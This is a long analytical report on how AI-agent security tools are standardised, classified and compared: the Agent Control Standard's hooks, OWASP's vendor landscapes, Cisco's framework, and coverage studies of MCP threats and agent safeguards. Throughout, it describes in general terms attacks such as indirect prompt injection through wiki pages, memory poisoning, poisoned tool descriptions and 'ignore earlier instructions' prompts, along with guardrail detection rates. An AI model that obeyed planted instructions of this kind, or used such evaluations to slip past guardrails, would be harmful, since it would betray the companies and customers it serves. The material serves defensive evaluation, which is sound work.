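The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to standardize where such rules are applied. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the publication of version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors. In September, OWASP announced that it had received the standard as a donation. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's short introduction, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, describes controls that a company can use across agent platforms and enforce while the agent runs.

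The standard relies on hooks, points where the agent's software pauses for a decision. Suppose the assistant is about to refund 80 euros. Before it calls the refund tool, its software sends the tool's name, inputs and session details to a separate program, which the standard calls a Guardian Agent. The guardian applies the company's rules and returns a verdict, which the assistant's software carries out. The Agent Control Standard launch announcement lists three verdicts (allow, deny and modify), while Fogel adds ask and defer.

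OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of the closely related Agent Observability Standard, specifies when each hook should act. The hook for retrieved documents acts after the search and before the model reads the results, so a guardian could remove a hidden instruction from a wiki page and let the assistant use the rest. For memory, one hook acts before the agent saves a note and another before the agent reads it back. The company could use the first to block a suspicious note and the second to remove one that an earlier check had missed.

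A draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks, a mandatory core and several optional profiles. The table shows how it deals with the company's four needs.

| Need | What the standard specifies | Part of the mandatory core? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Hooks before each tool call and after each result, and an inventory of what each tool can do | The hooks are, the inventory is not |
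| Identity | A way to authenticate agents, still in development at the May launch | No |
| Memory scope | Hooks for reading and writing memory, and an inventory of whether each store serves a session, a user, an organisation or everyone | No, though the draft recommends the hooks where possible |
| Logging | A linked record of each step, with optional formats for security monitoring software | The record is, the formats are not |

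A vendor could therefore truthfully claim to meet the core even if its platform gave the guardian no access to the assistant's memory. The company would have to ask for the memory hooks by name. Identity is the largest omission, because an agent's authority can change during a task. Fogel notes that this authority depends on the tools the agent is using and the sub-agents it has started.

Each log entry contributes to a running cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the data, so an auditor can detect changes to earlier entries. The core requires the hash to cover details of each step, but only the optional audit profile requires it to cover the content of the request. Without that profile, an auditor might be able to verify that the assistant called the refund tool but not that the recorded amount was genuine.

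The inventory is called an Agent Bill of Materials, which OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes as a dynamic list of an agent's components, including its models and tools. One optional profile reports changes during a session, and the company could use these reports to decide when to repeat its red-team tests. The profile could still miss altered replies from the currency server, but the hook on tool results would let the guardian inspect them.

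The standard specifies where developers should put a check and how it should return a verdict, but not which refunds to allow or how to recognise a planted instruction. Fogel says that vendors share the interface but choose their own implementations, so two conforming products could stop different attacks. A roadmap for the Agent Control Standard also postpones a working agent that supports deny and modify until version 3. A buyer should see a product block something before relying on a claim that it conforms.

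The buyer should also check which standard the seller means, because Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

The standard's hooks would make a useful set of categories for agent defences, although the standard itself does not classify products. "Checks tool inputs before the call" describes a product's position far more precisely than "guardrail" or "firewall".

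### Why defence tools are harder to sort than attack tools

The difficulty predates the current products. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) described it as practitioners faced it. Most could reach a model only through its provider's interface, so they could check inputs and outputs, restrict access and adjust the system's instructions, but not retrain the model. Many chose guardrails because these could work with any model or application.

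Rawat and colleagues argued that defenders have a broader task than attackers. An attacker needs a successful prompt, while an input filter has to block attempts before anyone knows whether they will succeed, so it is likely to block some harmless messages that resemble attacks. Which messages it should block also depends on the application. A question about explosives may be suitable for a defence contractor's assistant but not for a shop's.

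Their tests showed that the word "guardrail" gives little information about a product. The table shows the share of hostile prompts that each of two products detected in four of the test sets.

| Hostile prompts | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to ignore earlier instructions | 87% | 26% |
| Collected jailbreak prompts | 79% | 3% |
| General harmful requests | 1% | 98% |
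| Attacks with computed strings of characters | 0% | 84% |

The pattern suggests that Azure's product detected the wording of common tricks, while Llama Guard 2 detected harmful subjects. Both check the prompt before the model runs, so sorting tools by intervention stage would put them in the same group. A buyer would learn more from a description of what each product is meant to detect. These figures are from 2024 and do not cover the products' current versions.

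Rawat and colleagues trained a small classifier that detected at least 71% of the attacks in every set, including two sets not used in training. However, it wrongly flagged 29% of the prompts in a set of harmless edge cases, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none. The researchers concluded that a single guardrail for every kind of attack was unrealistic, and that companies should first define what their application must accept and block.

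Attack tools can have several uses, but a scanner can be described by the prompts it sends and the detectors it applies, whether it is testing Llama 3 or the company assistant. A defence tool's job often depends on where it is placed. The company could use Llama Guard to check employees' questions, retrieved wiki pages or the assistant's replies. It would need to test each use separately, because a model that recognises a harmful question may not recognise an instruction hidden in a page.

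The effect of a defence also depends on the model and the other controls used with it. A filter adds little when the model already refuses the same requests, as Llama Guard's results with Llama 3 showed. Wang and colleagues also tested Vicuna-13B, which was far easier to jailbreak, and found that some guardrails performed much worse with it. Similarly, a company with a strict refund limit relies less on its filter to prevent large losses, but the limit doesn't stop the assistant from revealing a customer's address.

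Later work has filled some of the gaps that Rawat and colleagues identified. Their taxonomy covered only single-turn attacks, and they asked for a systematic account of how to combine input filters, output filters and inspection of the model. Wang and colleagues supplied dimensions for describing these defences, added multi-turn attacks and measured the guardrails' delay and memory use. The Agent Control Standard adds tool calls and agent memory as points of control. Protection still has to be traded off against normal use, and no guardrail was best on every measure in Wang and colleagues' tests.

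## What makes a taxonomy vendor-neutral

A taxonomy is vendor-neutral if its categories and placements do not depend on any seller's interests. A biased taxonomy may favour one seller over its rivals, for example by defining multi-turn testing so narrowly that only one product qualifies. It may also favour sellers as a group over buyers by leaving out needs that a company can meet without buying anything, such as the assistant's refund limit, which the company can add to its own software. Rival sellers would probably notice the first kind of bias and complain, but none of them would gain by pointing out the second.

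Four questions help a buyer look for both:

1. Who chooses the categories?
2. Who places products in them?
3. Who checks the placements?
4. Who pays for the work?

A scheme can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, independent researchers might write good categories but then let vendors classify their own products.

### OWASP's answers

A working group identified the capabilities in OWASP's red-teaming taxonomy, and OWASP's *Project Governance* lets anyone join such a group. The project settles most matters by "lazy consensus", in which a member's proposal passes if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. Disputes go to the leader of the initiative, then to the core management team, then to the board. Only people in those positions have binding votes.

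Some of them have commercial ties. OWASP's *Core Team Member* page lists a director at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and a vice-president of the software company SAP. Clinton, a research lead on the landscape, also holds board and advisory roles with technology companies, according to SC Media's *Scott Clinton*. The project's governance rules do not require members to declare such interests or abstain from a vote, though the wider OWASP Foundation may have its own rules.

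Lazy consensus, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects, gives the most influence to people who follow the discussion closely. A seller can pay an employee to watch for proposals that affect its product. A buyer has little reason to do the same, so even an open group may hear far more from sellers than from buyers.

**Placements.** Clinton told ReversingLabs that OWASP revised its Q2 2026 landscape by mapping submitted solutions to risks and mitigations. He does not say who did the mapping or whether submitters proposed the mappings themselves. Sellers have the strongest reason to submit solutions. Listings had grown from fewer than 30 to nearly 200 by the time he spoke.

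OWASP reviews each submission for accuracy and rejects descriptions that mention competing products. That rule helps prevent favouritism between sellers. OWASP calls the landscape peer-reviewed and makes the same claim for all its research in the project charter. The leader of an initiative may ask a board of distinguished experts to validate the results but does not have to. OWASP names contributors and reviewers in the published work, so readers can look up their employers.

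The submission page does not explain who reviews an entry or what evidence a seller must provide. Reading a data sheet would confirm only what the seller claims, and testing the products would take a lot of work. The September directory contains 568 stage claims. If a volunteer spent half an hour on each, which is barely enough time to install many of these products, one full check would take 284 hours, or about seven working weeks.

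OWASP (2024) announced its sponsorship programme in November 2024, about three weeks after the date on its first landscape. The 11 inaugural sponsors included Lasso Security, for which Dror wrote his account of OWASP's stages. OWASP (2025) added nine more in April 2025, and another eight joined in March 2026, among them Straiker and NeuralTrust. According to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* page, the annual fee ranges from $7,500 for a small start-up at the Silver level to $35,000 for a large company at the Gold level.

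Sponsors receive publicity in return, including a logo in every project publication. OWASP promises on its *Become A Sponsor* page that sponsorship does not affect governance, and paying the fee does not give a sponsor a vote. The fees are modest for an established security company, and it seems unlikely that anyone could buy a category with them. But a sponsor's employee can earn a vote through contributions, and a sponsor's logo may appear on the same landscape that lists its product, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an endorsement.

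### Building a taxonomy step by step

A published procedure lets outsiders ask why a category exists. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) reviewed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. It classed 24 of them as intuitive, meaning the researchers had chosen categories that seemed sensible to them. Thirty papers did not identify their method.

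One definition of a taxonomy is a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, in which every object has exactly one characteristic per dimension. In a small taxonomy of attack tools, one dimension might be the target (generative or predictive AI) and another the source of the prompts (fixed or generated during the test). A tool that attacks both kinds of AI would break the rule until someone added "both" as a third characteristic of the target dimension.

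Their procedure has four main steps:

1. **State the purpose.** The researcher decides who will use the taxonomy and what for, then derives from this a "meta-characteristic" that every category must follow from. Someone classifying computers for buyers who care about speed would look at processors and memory. For buyers who care about ease of use, the same person would look at the interface.
2. **Set conditions for stopping.** Some are objective, such as a last round that added no new categories. Others need judgement, such as whether the taxonomy is concise and easy to extend.
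3. **Work from cases or from concepts.** Starting from cases, the researcher collects real objects, finds what they have in common and groups those traits into dimensions. Starting from concepts, the researcher proposes dimensions and then looks for objects that fit them.
4. **Check and repeat.** If the taxonomy does not meet the conditions, the researcher does another round, perhaps from the other direction.

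Nickerson and colleagues tried this on mobile phone applications. They began with three cases (voice calls, messaging and mobile television) and found two dimensions: whether the user interacts in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. They could not stop there because both dimensions were new and they knew of more applications. In the next round, they added five more cases, including mobile advertising and navigation.

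Later researchers have combined the two directions in a single project. For *A Taxonomy of Assets for the Development of Software-Intensive Products and Services*, Zabardast, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature and held focus groups at five companies to identify 57 types of software asset, so some of their evidence came from organisations that might use the taxonomy. But careful procedures have not become universal. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) published further guidance in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* because they were dissatisfied with the state of taxonomy research eight years after the original method appeared.

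A methodical taxonomy can still be biased, because all its categories follow from its purpose. A firewall seller could choose "how products inspect text" as the meta-characteristic, follow every step faithfully, and produce a taxonomy with no place for a refund limit. A buyer could at least see from the procedure where the bias came in.

### A buyer's matrix

Sounil Yu created the Cyber Defense Matrix, an older scheme for sorting security products, when he was chief security scientist at Bank of America. Yu (2021) explains in *The Cyber Defense Matrix* that he first wanted a way to evaluate and categorise vendors. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Cyber Defense Matrix*, he recalls that each vendor described the market in its own jargon, which made it hard to tell what their products did or how they matched the bank's needs.

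The matrix has five columns for the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and five rows for the things that need defending (devices, networks, applications, data and users). A buyer places each product in one or more of the 25 cells and looks for the empty ones.

Yu took the matrix's columns from a government framework, and his employer bought security products, so sellers had little influence on the design. SC Media's *Sounil Yu creates must have playbook in modern information security programs* reports that he later refined the matrix while working with YL Ventures, which invests in security companies, and then joined the vendor JupiterOne. However, the basic grid is so simple that a seller would struggle to skew it towards one product. OWASP adopted the matrix as a project, but an OWASP wiki page still lists mapping vendors to it as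 a task to do, so buyers have to make and check the placements themselves.

The matrix's simplicity also limits its use for AI. The company's input filter would go under "protect applications", and garak would probably go under "identify applications", since it looks for weaknesses. The assistant itself is harder to place because it is an application, its document store is data, and it has permissions much like a user's. A chat-window tester and a tool that plants hostile documents would share a cell, so the company could not see that it had one and lacked the other. The company could still find larger gaps, such as having no way to restore the wiki after someone poisons it.

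### How OWASP's scheme compares with the procedure

OWASP's accounts of its taxonomy match parts of Nickerson and colleagues' procedure:

| Part of the procedure | What OWASP and Clinton report |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | OWASP wants a common language, consistent comparison, gap analysis and repeatable evaluation |
| From concepts to cases | The working group started from team roles and needs, then applied the taxonomy to products |
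| From cases back to concepts | Neither reports whether the products led to changes in the categories |
| Conditions for stopping | Neither mentions any, though OWASP plans regular updates to the landscapes |

A taxonomy's neutrality depends partly on how its maintainers revise the categories after testing them on products. Without such testing, they may keep categories that nobody can apply consistently. But if they revise the taxonomy every time a product fits badly, sellers can gradually reshape it through their submissions. A public record of each change and the reason for it would let readers judge whether the change fixed a flaw or accommodated a seller.

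Two of Nickerson and colleagues' rules seem to conflict with OWASP's approach. Their definition of a taxonomy allows each object only one characteristic per dimension, but products in OWASP's directory are claimed to cover about two stages each. One of their suggested stopping conditions is that every characteristic must have at least one object. If OWASP applied this condition to a list of products, it would have to delete any capability that no product supplies, and buyers need those rows to find gaps.

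Both conflicts largely disappear if the taxonomy classifies capabilities instead of products. The capability "check a refund before payment" can have one stage (Deploy) and one team (blue), however many stages its sellers claim, and it stays in the taxonomy even if nobody sells it. Nickerson and colleagues want taxonomies to show openings for new applications, and their condition allows empty combinations as long as each separate characteristic has an example.

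### The conflict-of-interest objection

The case against calling OWASP's scheme neutral has three premises:

1. Sellers help to write the categories.
2. Sellers report their own coverage.
3. Sellers advertise the result.

If all three hold, a listing may largely repeat a seller's beliefs about its own product while benefiting from OWASP's reputation. Straiker illustrates the concern. It became a sponsor in March 2026, and its chief architect, Modalavalasa, describes himself as an active contributor to the project. OWASP's red-teaming landscape is dated 9 April. On 13 April, Modalavalasa announced on the company's website that Straiker appeared in all three landscapes. His post mentions his work on the project but not the sponsorship, and ends by inviting readers to talk to the sales team.

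Modalavalasa writes that most vendors appear in only one landscape, and he attributes Straiker's three appearances to a design that covers an agent's full lifecycle. He may be right, but the listings are weak evidence because they show only that OWASP accepted entries for Straiker in three documents. A company with a narrower product might also be listed three times if its marketing staff submitted an entry for each document.

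The premises are not equally well supported. Sellers certainly contribute to the project as a whole, and OWASP's March announcement quotes several who do, including NeuralTrust, Capsule Security and Fujitsu, but it does not show that any of them wrote entries in the red-teaming taxonomy. The second premise is probably true of most commercial listings, since OWASP relies on submissions, although its reviewers may correct some claims. Straiker's post is enough to show that the third happens.

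The scheme's review is open, so anyone may join a working group and object to a category that favours one product. Rival sellers have good reason to do so. Open review is therefore a good safeguard against favouritism between sellers, but it works less well when they share an interest, as they do in keeping a category such as "Adversarial Testing" broad enough for all their products to qualify.

OWASP describes capabilities without naming products, which helps because the taxonomy can then include needs that a company can meet without a purchase. Sellers in the group could still affect which needs get a row and how precisely the row describes them. This reply therefore weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it, and it isn't relevant to who fills in the marks.

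Letting vendors take part can also improve a taxonomy. A vendor that protects hundreds of assistants sees attacks that a company with one assistant may never encounter, and a taxonomy written without that knowledge would probably be out of date from the start. This justifies asking vendors for evidence but not giving them votes, since they could describe the attacks they have seen and leave the decisions to people with nothing to sell.

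These replies do little about self-reported coverage, the most serious of the three problems. If someone independent had tested each claim, a seller's advertisement would spread accurate information, and the seller's help with the categories would matter less. OWASP could reduce the problem with little effort by recording who made each placement, what evidence supports it and when someone last checked it. Buyers could then give a seller's unsupported claim less weight than the result of a trial. For now, buyers have to do much of the checking themselves, and OWASP has published criteria to help them assess vendors of AI red teaming.

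### Cisco's comparison of itself with others

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, took a different approach in December 2025. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, set out a threat taxonomy with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. The researchers work for Cisco, and they rate their own framework and four alternatives on seven dimensions:

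| Framework | Rated "Yes" | Rated "Partial" | Rated "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AI security | Lifecycle, supply chain | Harmful content, agents and tools, several media (such as text and images), unified integration |
| NIST | Lifecycle | The other six | – |
| OWASP | AI security | Lifecycle, agents and tools, supply chain | Harmful content, several media, unified integration |
| AI industry guidelines | – | All except unified integration | Unified integration |
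| Cisco | All seven | – | – |

Cisco's framework receives a "Yes" on all seven dimensions, and no alternative receives more than one. The choice of dimensions explains much of this. Four of Cisco's five design principles are integrating security threats with harmful content, lifecycle awareness, covering multiple agents, and covering several media, and at least five of the seven dimensions measure how well a framework follows them. A different author could add dimensions for brevity or for attacks documented in practice, and OWASP's Top 10 lists and ATLAS would then do much better.

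An appendix explains the ratings in prose but sets no threshold between "Partial" and "Yes", so another reader could reasonably give some different ratings. OWASP gets only "Partial" for agents and tools, even though its ratings cover both Top 10 lists and one of them is entirely about agents, apparently because a list of ten gives little detail. Cisco gets "Yes" there, even though Chang and colleagues planned to add a separate taxonomy for agents shortly after publication. They also criticise ATLAS for not prescribing controls, while acknowledging that the first release of their own framework does not map controls comprehensively.

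Some ratings are also out of date. Cisco rates ATLAS "No" for agents and tools, but MITRE has since added techniques for attacks on agents, including the poisoned tools described earlier. Cisco is unlikely to keep its table current with such changes, because it has little reason to improve a competitor's score.

Outside reviewers might have noticed that the main text calls technique 1.3 "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection", while the full list in the appendix calls it "Goal Manipulation". Two security teams that recorded a finding under that number could mean different attacks.

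Cisco's framework is still useful because it breaks attacks down far more finely than a Top 10 list, and a red team could use its sub-techniques to plan tests even if it distrusts the table. Cisco's interest is also plain from the title. Any one seller probably has less influence on OWASP's landscape, but that influence is harder to trace because it may lie in a working-group discussion or the wording of a submission. A buyer needs to allow for Cisco's bias in the comparison and for unverified claims in OWASP's listings.

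### When a listed company changes hands

In its March 2026 announcement, OWASP lists five former sponsors of its project that larger companies have bought: SPLX (bought by Zscaler), Pangea (CrowdStrike), CalypsoAI (F5), Lakera (Check Point) and Prompt Security (SentinelOne). OWASP presents the purchases as a sign of how much its frameworks have shaped the market, but they are at least as likely to reflect demand for the firms' technology, engineers and customers.

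Each acquisition creates work for whoever maintains the directory, because the new owner may rename the product, fold it into a larger platform or stop selling it. OWASP's older listing page has CalypsoAI under its own name, but a buyer would now have to deal with F5, which became a sponsor in March. If F5 submitted the same software under a new name and nobody removed the old entry, the directory would show one product as two.

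An acquisition can also affect a product's independence without changing its capabilities. Suppose the company bought its chat-window tester and its input filter from separate sellers so that neither would be testing its own work. If the filter's maker then bought the tester's maker, it would be testing its own filter, though both directory entries could still be accurate. Promptfoo raises a similar concern because OpenAI now owns it, and it tests both OpenAI's models and those of its rivals. A directory could show this with a column for the current owner.

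OWASP already tracks who owns its sponsors because their fees depend on company size. When a sponsor is sold, the new owner has 60 days to notify the project and pay any increase. The fee for a start-up at the lowest Silver rate would rise from $7,500 to $15,000 a year if a company with more than 1,000 employees bought it. The submission page sets no such deadline for correcting a directory entry. OWASP could ask new owners to correct the entry when they report the sale, but it would still have to find out about sales of companies in the directory that are not sponsors.

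## Coverage, and the gaps the taxonomies show

However a directory gets its entries, buyers use it to find out what a set of tools leaves out. They can do this with a coverage matrix, in which each row is a category from a taxonomy, each column is a tool, and a mark means that the tool addresses the category. Joint coverage is the number of rows with at least one mark, divided by the number of all rows. If a taxonomy has *n* categories and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the sets of categories that each of *k* tools addresses, then:

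joint coverage = |*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₖ| ÷ *n*

The top line counts each category once, however many tools address it. Adding up the tools' separate scores would count shared categories several times.

### Five tools and 38 threats

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use MCP, the protocol that connects the company assistant to its tools, and records which of them each of five products covers. Enkrypt AI's scanner and MCP-Scan each cover four threats, with one in common, so together they cover seven of the 38, or 18%. The table adds the other three products one at a time.

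| Tool | What it does | Threats covered | Threats it adds | Joint coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's scanner | Looks for vulnerabilities before use | 4 | 4 | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| MCP-Scan | Looks for malicious instructions in tool descriptions | 4 | 3 | 7 of 38 (18%) |
| Akto's proxy | Blocks threats and removes personal data while the system runs | 4 | 1 | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Promptfoo's proxy | Monitors the system and restricts access by role | 3 | 1 | 9 of 38 (24%) |
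| AI-Infra-Guard | Looks for attacks that combine several tools | 2 | 1 | 10 of 38 (26%) |

Shen and colleagues write that the five tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, or 47%. Their list of covered threats does not support that figure. It contains only 17 marks, and some threats are marked for more than one tool, so the tools together cover ten different threats. "At most 18" is technically consistent with ten, but a reader would probably remember 18, which is almost twice as high.

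The order of the rows affects how useful each product seems. Akto's proxy, listed third, adds one threat to those covered, but it would add none for a buyer who already owned the other four products. That buyer might still want it. Akto's proxy and Enkrypt AI's scanner get the same mark for command injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run unwanted commands. But the scanner looks for the weakness before anyone uses the server, while the proxy can stop an attack when the system is running.

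A buyer can draw up separate matrices for attack and defence tools. Shen and colleagues describe three of the products as scanners and two as proxies. The scanners cover eight threats and the proxies cover five, but only three threats are covered by both. MCP-Scan doesn't fit neatly into one group because it can also work while the system runs.

### The threats that no tool covered

Shen and colleagues name seven threats that none of the five products covers. One is indirect prompt injection, the threat posed by the company's planted wiki page. Another is a server that words its tool descriptions so that the model prefers its tools to a rival's. Three more are gradual changes in an agent's plans, a compromised agent that plants instructions in the context it shares with other agents, and agent activity that leaves no log. They link the remaining two threats to OWASP's category of human-agent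 trust exploitation.

Those seven are only a sample. The taxonomies list no tool for 28 threats, including direct prompt injection, credential theft and excessive tool permissions.

The researchers give no rule for when a product covers a threat and describe no tests of the products, so some of the blank cells are hard to interpret. For example, their first recommendation against unlogged activity is to install a proxy or gateway that logs every tool call. Two of the five products are proxies, and the researchers describe one of them, Promptfoo's, as a monitoring product, yet neither is marked in the row for that threat. The proxies may not record enough of what the agent decided, or the researchers may have overlooked the logging feature. Another analyst could reasonably have marked them as covering the threat.

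The blank row for indirect prompt injection in Shen and colleagues' matrix shows that five MCP products leave the threat uncovered, but it is little evidence of a gap in the rest of the market. The BlackIce collection of attack tools includes tests for this threat. Promptfoo also sells red-team software, but Shen and colleagues examined only its proxy.

### Missing threats, missing tools and unfilled categories

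People use the word "gap" for at least three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

A coverage matrix cannot show that its taxonomy omits a threat, because a threat with no row has no blank cells. Shen and colleagues made such omissions likely in two ways. They removed any candidate threat without documented evidence that someone had carried it out, either in a laboratory or against a real system. This keeps out speculation, but a new attack has no row until somebody demonstrates it. They also gave no number to threats that an older framework already described fully, so a company that used only their taxonomy could miss some familiar ones. The remedy is to compare taxonomies with each other and with recent incidents, and add any missing threats.

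In other cases the row exists, but no tool addresses it. Someone could build a product, although the company may be able to meet the need without one, as it did with its refund limit. A buyer can call this a gap in the market only after checking a reasonably complete set of tools, which five products are not.

Finally, tools may exist that the company does not have or does not use. For example, its own matrix has no mark for planting hostile documents, though it could write that test with a harness. It might also have bought a suitable product and never switched it on. The company can fix this kind of gap by buying a tool, changing settings or assigning staff time.

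A blank row may also mean that the threat does not apply. The company has only one assistant, so it does not need a defence against agents that poison each other's context. It should cross out that row, reduce *n* accordingly, and record the reason, because the row will matter if the company later connects the assistant to another agent.

### One attack or many

A mark can also overstate a product's coverage. A product that carries out one kind of prompt injection would get a mark in the same row as one that carries out fifty.

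In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a more careful scale. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some containing attacks, for developing and testing attack detectors. Each recording pairs the agent's messages and tool descriptions with a log of its tools' requests to the operating system's kernel, such as to open a file or connect to a network. The researchers then compared the recordings with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 list for LLM applications and 15 from an earlier guide to agentic threats.

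| Rating | What it means | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | At least one type of attack in the collection belongs to the category | 11 |
| Partial | The collection includes only the part of the category that the operating system can observe | 3 |
| Out of scope | The collection has no attack in the category | 11 |

King and colleagues describe the collection as spanning 14 of the 25 categories (56%), or 44% without the partial ones. They use "represented" to mean that an attack is present, and say they have not tried every variant OWASP names.

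The number of recordings shows how much that warning matters. Sensitive information disclosure and repudiation (hiding who did what) both count as represented, but the collection has 508 confirmed attacks that steal information and only 11 that undermine accountability, all by poisoning an audit log. A developer could learn much more about a detector from the information-stealing attacks than from the audit-log attacks.

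Privilege compromise gets a partial rating because the collection includes stolen credentials but not attacks on role-based permissions. The collection would not cover the temporary worker who opens a forbidden customer record through the assistant.

This scale would improve a product matrix, but it has no rating for thorough coverage, which a tester can claim only after listing an attack's variants. For indirect prompt injection, the company could list the four routes hostile text can take to its assistant: wiki pages, emails, replies from outside tools and notes in the memory file. A product that hides instructions only in emails would count as represented but cover only one of the four routes.

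King and colleagues give evidence that such routes matter. In their collection, a hostile command can arrive through a tampered MCP server, a file, a web page, a memory file or the user's message. They point out that MCP server scanners cannot detect attacks that arrive by the other routes, which make up 51% of the collection. If a taxonomy marked such a scanner as covering command injection, the mark would therefore apply to only one route.

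### Guidance on systems with several agents

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) measured a different kind of coverage. They scored 16 security and governance frameworks, which are documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and MITRE ATLAS, against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The study shows how well published guidance deals with each threat, but not whether any tool does.

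Approval fatigue, one of their threats, illustrates the difference. An agent system asks a person to approve so many actions that the person starts clicking "approve" without reading. A framework could score high if it included advice to reserve approval for risky actions, even if no product did this for companies. Someone could also sell a good product for approval fatigue when none of the frameworks mentions the problem.

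The researchers gave each framework a score on a three-point scale for every threat, and they expected an average of at least 2. The averages for the two weakest of their nine categories were far lower:

- Non-determinism, which concerns agents that plan and act differently from one run to the next, averaged 1.231 across the 16 frameworks.
- Data leakage averaged 1.340.

Five threats were not covered by any framework. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first overall with 65.3% and also led in the design phase. A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office led in the development and operational phases. A company that used only OWASP's framework would therefore miss the strongest guidance for when its assistant is running.

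Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework reached majority coverage of any single category. This seems to contradict the 65.3%, since a framework that covered most threats overall should cover most of them in at least one category. Both statements could be true if the percentage is a share of the highest possible score. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average of 1.96 is 65.3% of the maximum but still just below the expected 2. A framework with the lowest score on every threat would then get 33%, so the 65.3% would not mean that OWASP deals with about two-thirds of the threats.

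To build the list of threats, the researchers prompted a generative AI model with detailed descriptions of agent systems, and it produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for accuracy and relevance, and the researchers revised or removed some. This method can produce entries for attacks that nobody has tried yet, which Shen and colleagues would have deleted, and for problems that few security teams would consider attacks. The low score for non-determinism may reflect a serious omission in the frameworks, or it may be partly because their authors saw unpredictable planning as a quality problem rather than a security one.

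### Safeguards, and how many anyone has tested

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 publications and technical reports on attacks against agents, with a cutoff of July 2026. It identifies 284 distinct attacks and 452 distinct safeguards, and sorts the safeguards by what each one does. The examples in the table apply its definitions to the company assistant.

| Type of control | Example for the company | Safeguards | Share |
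|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Let the assistant use only approved tools | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Scan retrieved pages for hidden instructions | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Give the assistant narrow permissions and no access to other networks | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Delete a poisoned note from the memory file | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Cancel stolen credentials and tell affected customers | 2 | 0.4% |

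The boundary between the last rows and the others is uncertain. Truong-Le and colleagues include logs and audit trails in recovery controls but elsewhere describe audit logging as detective. Combining corrective and recovery controls avoids some of this difficulty, and the total is still only 16 of 452, or 3.5%.

These figures cover what researchers have written about, and companies may already have suitable tools that no paper on agents discusses. For example, ordinary backup software can restore a wiki page. It helps less with an assistant's memory, because the company has to work out which notes are false and when they first appeared. The shortage of published work probably matters most for memory.

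The researchers also recorded 660 cases in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of these links, or 42%, came with a direct assessment of that safeguard against that attack. The researchers then rated the assessed links:

- **Strong (32 links).** The safeguard dealt with the core of the attack and left little chance of success under the test conditions.
- **Partial (107).** It clearly reduced success or harm, but important ways around it remained.
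- **Limited (139).** The protection was weak, indirect or easily broken.

Strong links make up 11.5% of those assessed and about 5% of all 660. Someone building a coverage matrix from this literature could easily mark every linked cell, but more than half of those marks would have no test behind them. Even tested defenses may be weak. AgentPoison, for example, is an attack that plants text in the documents an agent searches, much like the company's false wiki page. The original study tried a filter for improbable text and a method that rewrites the search query. Truong-Le and colleagues rated both as limited, but both could still be marked in the matrix. A mark therefore doesn't show that a product works against the threat.

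### Where the studies agree and clash

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates known threats from tested ones. The review groups the threats in 66 studies into 32 families, then examines 22 red-teaming studies that attacked an agent and published code, prompts, data or other materials.

| Source | What it counts | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
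| Shen and colleagues | Products | 38 MCP threats | Five products cover ten threats |
| King and colleagues | Types of recorded attack | 25 OWASP categories | 11 represented, three partial |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Guidance in frameworks | 193 multi-agent threats | No framework covers most of any category |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Published safeguards | 284 attacks on agents | 32 of 660 links are strong |
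| Baek and colleagues | Red-teaming studies | 32 threat families | 16 of 22 studies test single agents |

These studies can be compared by the subjects they neglect, but not by their percentages, because each percentage has a different numerator and is based on a different list.

All four sources cover multi-agent systems thinly. None of the five MCP products covers the poisoning of shared context, and King and colleagues have no recordings for OWASP's three multi-agent categories. Only six of the 22 studies in Baek and colleagues' review test multi-agent systems, and 18 of the 284 attacks in Truong-Le and colleagues' review are multi-agent. These results are weaker evidence of a gap than four independent findings would be. King and colleagues have no multi-agent recordings because they chose to study single agents, and the two reviews draw on some of the same research, including AgentPoison.

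Human oversight is another common omission. OWASP has categories for overwhelming human reviewers and for manipulating people, but King and colleagues put both out of scope. Baek and colleagues find relatively few tests of oversight among their 22 studies. The lack of products may matter less here than it seems, because a company that wants its managers to read approval requests carefully can send them fewer requests without using a tool.

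The taxonomies differ most clearly on prompt injection. It appears in 38 of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, more than any other class of attack. Baek and colleagues also find it among the most heavily tested threats, and King and colleagues have recordings of it. Yet Shen and colleagues give none of their five products a mark for it. The most likely explanation is that they chose scanners and proxies for MCP, which are a small part of the market. Much of the work on prompt injection has gone into attack tools, guardrails and research prototypes.

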